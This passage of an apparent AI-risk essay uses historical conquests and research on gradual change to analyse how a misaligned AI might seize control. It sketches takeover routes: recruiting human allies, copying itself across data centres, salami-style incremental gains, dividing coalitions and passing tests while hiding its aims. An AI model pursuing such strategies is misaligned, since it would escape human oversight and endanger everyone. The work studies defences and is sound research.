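In 1937, Germany covered about 470,000 square kilometres, or 14% of its later peak. Based on the approximate area of each conquest, it passed 20% of that peak in September 1939 and 80% in the autumn of 1941. Its rise time was therefore about two years, a twentieth of the Mongols' and equivalent to a doubling time of six months. Strictly speaking, Taagepera's measure doesn't apply, because it requires a stable maximum and the Allies had destroyed the empire by May 1945. In his 1978 paper, Taagepera gives Hitler's and Napoleon's empires as examples of states that grew huge within a century or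 even a decade and crumbled as quickly.

Germany's land campaigns before the invasion of the Soviet Union took less than six months in total, spread over more than three years. Germany spent the rest of that time rearming, negotiating and moving its armies into place. The fighting was very fast, but other governments had most of their time to respond during the pauses between campaigns.

France fell in six weeks, although together with Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands it had roughly as many divisions as Germany and more tanks. The German attack began on 10 May 1940. Armoured units crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany won without first outgrowing France, because one breakthrough in the right place made most of the French army useless. The response-window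 formula leaves out surprise attacks like this one, which can make a comparison of resources badly misleading. Afterwards, Germany left much of the daily administration and policing to French officials, so it needed far fewer of its own people than if it had run the country itself.

Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. They also killed about three million Soviet prisoners of war, mostly through starvation, exposure and disease, along with about 1.8 million non-Jewish Polish civilians, millions of Soviet civilians, and hundreds of thousands of Roma and disabled people. The war in Europe as a whole killed roughly 40 million people.

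Much of the killing happened in short bursts after the army had taken control. About two million Soviet prisoners died between June 1941 and February 1942. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that at least three-quarters of the Holocaust's victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that at least three-quarters were dead eleven months later. A conquest that takes years can therefore still kill millions of people within months, and by the time the killing starts, the people under occupation have very few ways to stop it.

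### The Mongols and the East India Company

The Mongols needed decades because they had to win many separate wars. Genghis Khan united the tribes of Mongolia in 1206. According to the Mongols' own chronicle, he organised them into 95 units of a thousand men, while northern China alone had perhaps 50 million people. Between 1215 and 1222, Mongol territory more than doubled, from 5 to 11 million square kilometres by Taagepera's figures. The growth was mostly in central Asia and Iran, where the Khwarezm empire collapsed within about two years of the invasion in 1219. China held out much longer, the north until 1234 and the south until 1279, and the Mongols recruited large numbers of Chinese soldiers and engineers to defeat it.

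An empire's rise time also depends on when one thinks its growth ended. Taagepera counts the Mongol Empire as a single state until 1309. Seshat, a database of historical societies, puts the empire's peak between 1251 and 1259, when Mongol rule was most unified. Measuring growth only up to 1260 shortens the rise time from about 40 years to about 30.

The English East India Company took even longer. The Mughal emperor granted it trading rights in 1617, and Marchetti and Ausubel note that it was too weak to challenge him for a century. The Mughal empire then broke up for other reasons. By Taagepera's figures, it shrank from 4 million square kilometres in 1690 to 0.2 million in 1770.

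At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company troops, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive won largely because he had made a secret deal with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fight and became Bengal's new ruler. In 1765, the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes and used the money to hire more Indian soldiers. It had roughly 200,000 troops by the early 1800s, and in 1818 it defeated the Marathas, its last serious rivals for control of most of India.

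The Company thus spent 140 years as a trader and then about 60 as a conqueror. The best candidate for a point of no return is 1765, when Indian taxes began to pay for the conquest of India. The Company still controlled only a small part of the country, so anyone judging the threat by its territory would have had little warning.

### Three small forces with local allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the most influential use of this history in the debate about AI. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, chose three men from Spain and Portugal who conquered far larger powers within a few years of each other.

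Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, until an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses in the summer of 1520. He then allied with Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and raised a general revolt. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The city fell that August.

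Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him prisoner. He then ruled through Atahualpa and later through other Incas. The Spaniards fought a major rebellion and one another, and did not gain full control until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden, Portugal could not reliably close the Red Sea route. Albuquerque still gained a dominant position in the ocean's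 trade within nine years. His conquests barely appear in Taagepera's data because the ports covered so little land.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it invades, and quarrels internally. It needs better technology and more cunning than its opponents, but not much more. He doesn't think better weapons alone explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have succeeded. He guesses that they would have lacked the experience Spain and Portugal had gained from similar conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast.

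For AI, this means a takeover would not require nanomachines or any other new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers. That faction wins, but by the end its advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He adds that this could happen during a slow takeoff, with many AIs in the world, if one of them were somewhat better than the rest.

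The role of allies is the strongest part of the argument. Cortés's side grew from about 500 men to at least 81,000 in 25 months. It doubled about every three and a half months, while Mongol territory took about ten years to double. His force could grow that fast because the Tlaxcalans already had warriors, food and a reason to fight. An AI that recruited people in the same way wouldn't have to wait for robot factories to be built.

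However, the allies also make the conquest less of a victory against the odds. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army at Tenochtitlan, and many historians now describe its fall as a war among Mexican states in which one side had Spanish help. The "minuscule share" of resources counts only what Cortés brought with him and leaves out his allies' forces. He ended up in charge of the winning coalition and then broke its treaties. The resources an AI owns could likewise be a very poor measure of the force it could soon command.

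The argument is much weaker when it substitutes intelligence for experience. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. That is possible, but the three cases aren't evidence for it, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. The Aztecs and Incas also had no idea that Europeans existed until shortly before the invasions, whereas people today build and test AI systems and have argued for decades about whether they might rebel.

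### The objections about disease and selection

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe and Africa eventually killed as much as 90% of the native population of the Americas, while most Spaniards were immune to the worst of them. In Mexico, smallpox killed a new Aztec emperor in 1520, a few months before the siege. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If disease was the main reason the Spanish won, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics rather than clever conquerors. The history of Africa supports the objection, since European states conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria as well as far better guns.

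Kokotajlo responded by adding a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books on the subject.

There are good replies to the objection. The 90% decline took about a century and several epidemics, so most of those deaths came after the conquests. By Kokotajlo's figures, the Aztecs still had at least 80,000 warriors after the smallpox of 1520, or 80 for every Spaniard. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Albuquerque had no such advantage in Asia, where people had lived with the same diseases for as long as Europeans had.

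But counting warriors misses part of the damage an epidemic does. If it kills an emperor, his heir and half his commanders, the army can still be large but unable to act together. Albuquerque is also a weaker counterexample than he seems, because he took ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them. The withdrawn caveat therefore seems about right for Mexico and Peru. The argument still applies to people today, because societies are often in some kind of turmoil, and rapid progress in AI could itself cause a good deal of it.

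The second objection is that anyone can find three spectacular successes in thousands of years of war. Kokotajlo answers that the three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, which would be an odd coincidence if they were only lucky or gifted. He also denies that the conquistadors failed many times for each success, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

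The first answer is reasonable, but the second overlooks several disasters. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States between 1539 and 1543, lost about half and conquered nothing. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and Spain never subdued the Mapuche in southern Chile.

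In these failed conquests, invaders had to defeat each group separately, because neither the Mapuche nor the peoples of Florida had an emperor to kidnap or a central treasury or tax system to take over. The Incas had all of these, along with 40,000 kilometres of roads, and Marchetti and Ausubel describe their "ferociously centralized organization" as paralysed when Pizarro struck. The speed of conquest depended as much on how the victim was organised as on the attacker's strength. A modern country that ran its army, payments and power supply through one AI system would resemble the Inca empire in this respect.

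### Why an AI's conquest could run at a different speed

An AI could copy itself, which no conqueror could do. Mongol archers trained for years from childhood, and an empire that ran short of loyal officers had to wait for more to grow up or trust people it had just defeated. If an AI needed 100 chips to run and gained control of data centres that held a million, it could have 10,000 trained copies at work within hours. Another tenfold increase would take nine million more chips, so after that first jump the number of copies would grow much more slowly, limited by how fast industry could make chips.

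Copies of one AI might also avoid two problems that broke up earlier empires. The first was that rulers had to give distant governors enough power to govern without letting them become independent. Taagepera links the sudden increase in the size of empires around 600 BC to better ways of doing this. The second was that rulers died. The conqueror Timur held 4.4 million square kilometres in central Asia and Iran at his death in 1405, and his heirs held 2.7 million ten years later. Copies of an AI could share the same goals and need no successor, so the tendency of fast conquests to collapse early would be little reassurance. But identical copies would also share the same weaknesses, so a method that exposed or disabled one might work on all of them.

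Armies advance from a border, and until the telegraph their orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Each conquest also gave the next victim some warning. AI systems already operate inside most countries and can exchange messages in less than a second, so they could act in many capitals at once. That would remove the pauses between campaigns, which took up most of the time Germany spent expanding before 1941.

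Lacking bodies, however, would slow an AI down. Cortés could threaten an emperor with a sword, but an AI without robots would need a person to do it. It would have to persuade, pay or deceive every soldier, guard and repair crew, and any of them might reveal its plans. The closest precedent is the East India Company, which took about 60 years to conquer India, mostly with Indian soldiers and Indian money. Unlike the Company, an AI could negotiate with millions of people at once, but it would still have to wait for people to carry out its orders.

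Finally, past conquerors needed living subjects. The Aztecs let defeated rulers keep their places as long as they paid tribute. Even Germany, whose planners in 1941 expected tens of millions of Soviet people to starve, had more than seven million foreign workers on its farms and in its factories by 1944, most of them brought there by force. Governing subjects could take far longer than defeating their rulers. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon, but Spain then spent 40 years bringing Peru under control. Until it had enough robots, an AI would have a similar reason to keep people alive, and governing them would slow it down too. Once it no longer needed people, it could avoid that delay by killing them.

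## How states responded to Nazi Germany and other expanding powers

The argument that a slow takeover is less dangerous than a fast one depends on people using the extra time to stop it. Nazi Germany is an obvious test, because almost nine years passed between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and December 1941, when the United States entered the war. The other powers eventually stopped Germany, but only after it had conquered most of Europe.

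### Decisions from 1933 to 1941

British planners recognised the danger early. In February 1934, a committee of senior officials and the heads of the armed forces called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" and proposed a five-year rearmament programme. The cabinet took five months to decide, then halved the proposed money for the army and gave more to the air force.

In March 1935, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would introduce conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned this a month later. But in June, Britain signed a separate agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own. France signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union in May but put off the military talks that would have made it useful. In August, the US Congress provided for a ban on arms sales to all countries at war,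 whether they were aggressors or victims.

On 7 March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, the border region that Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. French intelligence had expected the move, but the high command counted police and Nazi party formations as soldiers and put the German force at almost 300,000. Only about 20,000 regular troops had marched in. The generals told ministers, who faced an election in seven weeks, that a response would require a large mobilisation. Within days, the French government decided not to act alone, and Britain would not support the use of force.

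After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed talks on collective action. Britain declined a week later. Its military chiefs had just advised that it could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, the likely next target.

That crisis peaked in September. Czechoslovakia had mobilised more than a million men behind strong border fortifications, and France had a treaty obligation to defend it. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times in fifteen days. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to give Hitler the Sudetenland, which contained most of the fortifications. Neither Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet Union took part in the talks.

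Hitler had claimed that he only wanted to unite Germans in one state. His occupation of Prague on 15 March 1939 made that claim impossible to believe, and British policy changed quickly. Sixteen days later, Britain promised to defend Poland, and within six weeks of the occupation it announced conscription.

Britain and France were much slower to seek the ally that could have made the promise effective. The Soviet Union proposed a three-way alliance in April, and Britain took three weeks to reply. In August, a British and French military mission travelled to the Soviet Union by slow passenger ship. The talks stalled because Poland would not let the Red Army cross its territory. Germany's foreign minister then flew to Moscow and signed a non-aggression pact in a single day. Germany invaded Poland nine days later. Britain and France declared war on 3 September, but the French army advanced only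 a few kilometres into Germany before it withdrew.

The fall of France in June 1940 changed American policy more than the previous seven years of Nazi rule had. Congress approved a huge naval expansion in July and the country's first peacetime draft in September. Lend-Lease, which allowed the president to supply Britain without immediate payment, took two months to pass and became law in March 1941. Even so, the House of Representatives voted to extend the draftees' service that August by a margin of only one vote. Stalin meanwhile enlarged the Red Army to about five million men, but he also supplied Germany with oil and grain and dismissed repeated warnings of the German attack that came in June 1941.

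### Why Britain appeased Germany

Historians disagree about whether British leaders misunderstood Hitler or understood him and decided to wait. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that leaders recognised the Nazi threat and waited deliberately, without expecting concessions to prevent a war. In this account, leaders believed that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. In a variant of this view, Chamberlain hoped to deter war altogether. Bombers would threaten German cities, while fighters would deny Germany a quick victory and force it into a long war that favoured the British Empire.

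The opposing view is that "buying time" was an excuse invented afterwards. According to the blog review *On Appeasement*, Tim Bouverie argues in his book that Chamberlain meant appeasement to be permanent and was reluctant to speed up rearmament even after Munich. Bouverie adds that Germany out-armed Britain in 1938 and 1939. The reviewer finds the book a powerful indictment of the Conservatives of the 1930s, but complains that it gives the buying-time argument only a few paragraphs.

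*When states appease* argues that leaders are most likely to appease an enemy when the need for more security conflicts sharply with their domestic political priorities. Chamberlain faced a growing German threat, but he also had strong party and electoral reasons to spend money on other things. This explanation is partly compatible with the view that appeasement was meant to buy time to rearm, because a government can want that time and still be unwilling to pay for rearming quickly.

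Whatever Chamberlain intended, delaying war helped Britain in the air. In September 1938, only about five of its roughly thirty fighter squadrons had modern aircraft. A year later about 26 did, and radar stations covered much of the coast facing Germany. The delay also helped politically, because several self-governing dominions, including Canada and South Africa, were unwilling to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1938 but joined the war in 1939.

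On land, the delay helped Germany more. The Allies lost about 35 Czechoslovak divisions, and Germany gained the country's arms factories. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked in the west in 1940 relied on Czech-designed tanks. Germany was also arming faster, spending roughly 17% of its output on its armed forces in 1938, compared with about 8% in Britain. The gain in the air mattered less than it seems, since German bombers could barely have reached London in 1938 without bases in France or the Low Countries. Delay helps a defender only if the defender gains more from it than the attacker does, and the year after Munich probably helped Germany more than the Allies.

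### Why Germany lost

Germany's early victories did not decide the war, because they left larger economies undefeated. The American economy alone was more than twice the size of Germany's in 1938. In 1943, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together built about 147,000 aircraft, while Germany built about 25,000. The Allies needed some of their aircraft to fight Japan, but they still had an overwhelming advantage over Germany.

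The American, British and Soviet economies were hard for Germany to reach. German bombers could not cross the Atlantic to attack American factories, and the German army could not cross the Channel while Britain controlled the sea and the air above it. In the second half of 1941, the Soviet Union moved about 1,500 large factories east, mostly to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. It then fought most of the German army for three years, suffering terrible losses, while American production grew.

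Reserves of power are useless if the states that hold them give up. In late May 1940, with France collapsing, Britain's five-man War Cabinet spent three days debating whether to ask Italy to explore peace terms. Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain as prime minister, persuaded the others to fight on. If Britain had stopped fighting, Germany could have attacked the Soviet Union without an enemy in the west, and the United States would have had no base near Europe.

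Hitler's own decisions also did much to create the coalition. Britain and France chose to go to war with Germany, but the Soviet Union entered because Germany invaded it. The United States was already arming Britain and escorting convoys, but Germany declared war on it first, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Neither of these two countries, the strongest powers, had chosen to start fighting Germany despite almost nine years of warning. A more patient enemy might have left one of them alone until it had defeated the other.

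### How often states unite against a conqueror

According to balance-of-power theory, conquerors usually fail because other leading states combine against any state that threatens to dominate them all. Political scientists developed the theory mainly from modern European history. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests it on other periods and regions, using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the same project at book length. The cases include Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

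For each case, the researchers asked whether power stayed divided among several states and whether those states had tried to keep it divided. They counted an alliance as balancing only if its purpose was to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. An alliance with that state against a local rival counted as the opposite. They also looked for internal balancing, in which a threatened state strengthens itself, often by copying the leading state's army or administration. They included it because balancing might have occurred and failed.

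The results contradicted the theory. Kaufman and colleagues wrote that one state came to dominate "over and over again" in these cases. The book also includes a wider count of the decades different systems spent with one, two or more leading powers. According to the book summary *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the editors conclude that balancing has operated only about half the time.

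Eight cases are a small sample, and ancient empires left more records than the alliances that stopped would-be empires. The cases are therefore better evidence that balancing can fail than of how often it does. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post by a reviewer of four books in this field, similarly argues that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory but may be compatible with a weak one.

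Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why threatened states fail to unite. Each would rather let the others bear the burden of the war, and those farthest from the danger have the most reason to wait. Some join the conqueror for a share of the gains. Others can't tell which rising state is the real threat, or they fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger power far away. All of this happened in the 1930s, when Poland feared the Red Army as well as the German one, and Stalin took half of Poland in return for staying out of the war.

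Ancient China shows that states may fail to stop an expanding power even when they have centuries to respond. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares China's competing states between 656 and 221 BC with those of Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both systems had frequent wars and shifting alliances, but Europe stayed divided while the state of Qin conquered all its rivals. Hui explains that a state seeking domination can defeat a coalition by dividing its members, deceiving them and reforming its own government to raise more soldiers and taxes. Qin began its decisive reforms in the fourth century BC, more than a hundred years before the final campaigns, which destroyed the last six rival states in under ten years.

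States also resist some kinds of power more than others. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often united against the strongest land power. They united much less often against the leading sea power, and more of them allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An AI that sold useful services would look more like a trading partner than an invading army, which suggests that states might not unite against it even if its real aim was control.

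### Salami tactics and faits accomplis

A conqueror can also delay resistance by taking a little at a time, an approach known as "salami tactics". The name goes back to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the 1940s that he had cut off his rivals like slices of salami. Each step is a fait accompli, a change made without the victim's consent, and the victim must then accept it or escalate.

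The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), compares gradual expansion to a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each step goes only a little further than what they have just allowed. Each concession also changes what the other side expects. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then fought for Texas, Schelling writes, "We virtually told them they could have Texas".

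*Salami Tactics* (2021) turns the idea into a formal model with two stages. An expanding state decides whether to seize something, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate, by force or by other means such as sanctions. In simplified form, the rival should retaliate only if

p × (v + q × f) > c

Here p is the chance that retaliation succeeds, v is the value of what the rival has just lost, f is the value of everything the other state might take later, q is the chance that the other state will try to take it, and c is what the rival would lose by retaliating.

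Suppose an aggressor wants ten slices, each worth 1 to the defender. Fighting costs 5, and it always recovers the latest slice and prevents further losses. The defender's decision then depends on how likely it thinks the aggressor is to continue:

| Latest slice taken | Value of the slices still to come | Chance of further aggression needed to justify fighting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | More than 44% |
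| Third | 7 | More than 57% |
| Fifth | 5 | More than 80% |
| Sixth | 4 | Fighting never pays |

As an aggressor takes territory slice by slice, less remains to protect, so the defender needs to be surer of the aggressor's intentions before fighting. Each slice also provides evidence of those intentions, and the defender should fight if that evidence builds up faster than the stakes shrink. By 1939 it had, partly because the later slices were the most valuable. Britain and France had much more to lose in a German attack on themselves than they had lost when Germany annexed Austria.

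According to *Salami Tactics*, the method is most attractive when retaliation would be very damaging, the step is easy to take and hard to reverse, the victim does not fear further losses, and the aggressor expects more gains to follow. Hitler worked hard to calm fears of further losses. He justified the annexation of Austria by national self-determination, a principle the democracies themselves had championed, and called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe.

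Many aggressors stop after a small gain, so a government that treats every such gain as the start of a world conquest will fight many unnecessary wars. Jeffrey Record, a defence analyst, argues that the appeasement of Hitler has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than any other event. President Lyndon Johnson cited the Munich agreement to justify the war in Vietnam, where the comparison misled him badly.

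Small seizures are now the usual form of conquest. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side looks for ways to gain without attacking and the other sets red lines to deter it. Using data on land grabs since 1918, he found that two-thirds targeted a "gray area", such as an unclear border or an island between two countries. Grabs there were less likely to start a war.

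His published count of 2017 compares two ways of taking territory. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* reports the results:

| Period | Land grabs by fait accompli | Territory given up under an explicit threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| Total | 112 | 13 |

The total of 112 includes 28 immediate attempts by victims to retake land, which Altman counts as separate land grabs. Victims therefore tried to reverse a third of the 84 original seizures immediately. The count leaves out conquests by brute force, such as Germany's defeat of France or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and does not measure how often small seizures add up to a large conquest. It therefore supports the claim that states often succeed with a single small seizure, but not the claim that they can complete a large conquest through a series of them.

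The amount of territory an aggressor tries to take strongly affects the response. The National Interest predicted that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv in 2014 as well as Crimea. Russia did attack Kyiv in 2022, and Ukraine fought, with weapons from dozens of countries that had done little about Crimea. Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends his data to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). He finds that many wars since 1945 began when a state misjudged how much its victim would tolerate. A superintelligence might make fewer such mistakes.

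### Whether the same conditions would hold against AI

Time helped against Germany because governments eventually recognised Hitler's aims, enough of them fought on the same side, and from the beginning they had a reserve of power that he could not reach. Britain took until March 1939 to recognise his aims, if recognition is dated by its change of policy rather than by the warnings of 1934. The three main Allies were not all at war with Germany until December 1941.

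Gradual conquest would probably be harder to recognise with AI. Foreign observers could count German divisions, and nobody could explain away German tanks in Prague. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid resistance would have no reason to do anything so obvious. It might instead gain control of one more ministry or power grid, which people might hand over willingly because the AI ran it well. But people can test an AI system and study its internal workings before they give it power, an advantage Chamberlain lacked. How much this helps depends on whether the AI can recognise the tests and behave well during them.

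*Salami Tactics* recommends making the aggressor, not the defender, decide whether to escalate. For AI, this might mean that any authority people give a system expires after a fixed time unless they renew it. An AI that wanted to keep its authority once it expired would have to resist openly, rather than just keep it until people tried to take it back. The rule would fail if renewal became routine, as it easily could once nobody remembered how to do the work without AI.

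Governments might fail to unite against an AI hostile to all of humanity, even though it would give them all the same reason to resist. Germany threatened both the Soviet Union and the Western democracies, yet it persuaded Stalin to help it for almost two years. An AI could use Qin's methods of dividing a coalition and make separate offers to many governments and companies at once. Each would know that refusing might benefit a rival.

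A reserve of outside powers is the condition most likely to be missing. Kaufman and colleagues discuss how powers from outside the central system, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance in Europe. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside power, and distance offers little protection against software. The nearest equivalent would be weapons, power stations, communications and factories that people could operate without AI, or AI systems they had good reason to trust. People would have to maintain these deliberately, at some cost, during the years when they seemed unnecessary.

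Germany's enemies also benefited from waiting because their economies could outproduce it once they mobilised. Suppose instead that a coalition starts with a hundred times an AI's resources and grows by 3% a year, while the AI's resources double every year. The AI catches up in about seven years. If the coalition increases the share of its resources devoted to the conflict fivefold, as Britain roughly did after 1938, it delays this by less than two and a half years, and it can do so only once. For a longer delay, the coalition would have to slow the AI's growth, for example by cutting off its supply of chips and electricity.

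## Experiments on how people notice gradual change

People can slow an AI's growth only if they notice it in time. A popular story suggests that they won't. A frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in slowly heated water supposedly stays until it dies.

Contrary to the boiling frog story, healthy frogs try to escape from gradually heated water. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog tried to escape as the water warmed, while one whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. Some experimenters in the 1870s reported that intact frogs would also stay if the heating was slow enough. But the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians cope with heat, said that frogs warmed by about 1°C a minute become more and more active and jump out if they can.

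The evidence suggests that people soon stop remarking on a change that still bothers them, but they can usually see it if someone shows them a record of it.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

The largest study of this kind, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with that week's temperature, the average for the same place and week in 1981–1990, and the temperatures of recent years. Because some places had changed more than others, they could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures after experiencing them for years.

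In cold seasons, people at first posted more about the weather when a week was 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average. After about five years of such cold, they no longer did. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Comments on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

People still minded the weather. The researchers also used software to score the mood of posts that didn't mention it, and extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure.

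A moving baseline can hide most of a steady change. If people compare something that rises by r each year with its level L years ago, they always perceive a change of r × L. Suppose AI systems take over another two percentage points of a government's decisions every year, and people compare the present with five years ago. They will see a rise of 10 points after ten years and still see 10 after forty, when the total rise is 80. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a high-emissions climate projection and found that, despite the strong warming, an average of 26% of years this century would seem cooler than expected.

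Twitter posts show what people think is worth mentioning, which is not quite the same as what they notice. Someone may stop complaining about the heat and still know that the climate has changed. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* pointed out that the study doesn't show whether the effect changes people's views on climate change, which also depend on politics. The study therefore supports Kuhlemann's claim that people get used to each year's deterioration, but not the further claim that they neglect the danger as a result.

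### The same warming in two kinds of graph

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a record is presented affects how serious a slow change seems. They told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skate on a lake in winter. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trends were equally strong.

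The group that saw the freezing record gave the impact of climate change an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature group's average was 6.6, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings were also higher for the freezing record in a replication with 440 people. In an experiment with 247 people that used data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 for the freezing record and 6.7 for the temperature record.

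Part of the difference seems to come from an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, with 398 people, the researchers generated freezing and temperature records with a constant rate of change. Even so, 73% of those who saw a freezing record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a shift also rated the impact higher. A statistical model of an ideal observer produced the same error, because a run of winters without ice looks like a change in the odds, while slightly warmer winters can pass for ordinary variation.

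The lower rating of 6.6 is still well above the middle of the scale. In another experiment, people who saw temperature graphs rated the impact higher than people who saw no climate data. They could therefore see slow warming once someone had recorded and plotted it. But participants gave up nothing by rating a graph, so the experiments don't show whether a more striking graph would make anyone accept a costly policy.

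### How the idea of a threat changes

People may also change what they count as a threat. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

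The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening, and when 84 students decided which proposed experiments were too unethical to allow. The drift also persisted in other versions of the dot experiment, where the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who managed it best.

The researchers tested the opposite case, which corresponds to a growing danger, on only 22 students. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If the same applies to AI incidents, officials who see a growing number of serious cases each month may stop counting the minor ones, and their tally would then rise more slowly than the danger.

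The published effect sizes are hard to interpret because they are regression coefficients for the way colour, time and experimental group interact: 12.5 for the first dot experiment, 4.8 for the faces and 5.1 for the proposals. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a more familiar measure from a later pilot experiment, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations when blue dots became rare. It also reports a full replication based on the answers of 51 people recruited online.

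The replication confirmed the effect, but only when people received no feedback. When a message after each answer told them whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare. In the pilot, this reversed effect was twice as large as the original one. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes". In earlier research on simulated airport screening, people similarly missed many more weapons when only 2% of bags contained one than when half did.

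The original effect is less reliable in realistic tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells as these fell from 50% to 20% of the images. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. In another experiment, 419 young women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight as thin ones became more common. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology experiments, did not find this effect with 201 women in 2024, but thought the design was probably not sensitive enough to detect it.

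Someone reviewing AI system alerts that are nearly all harmless is in much the same position as the people who received feedback, and may start to dismiss real warnings. The problem could be worse outside the laboratory, because investigators find out which alarms were false but often never learn what they missed. Using software instead of people won't necessarily help. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network missed 39% of the items in it but recognised nearly all of those in the common category.

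### Exponential growth bias

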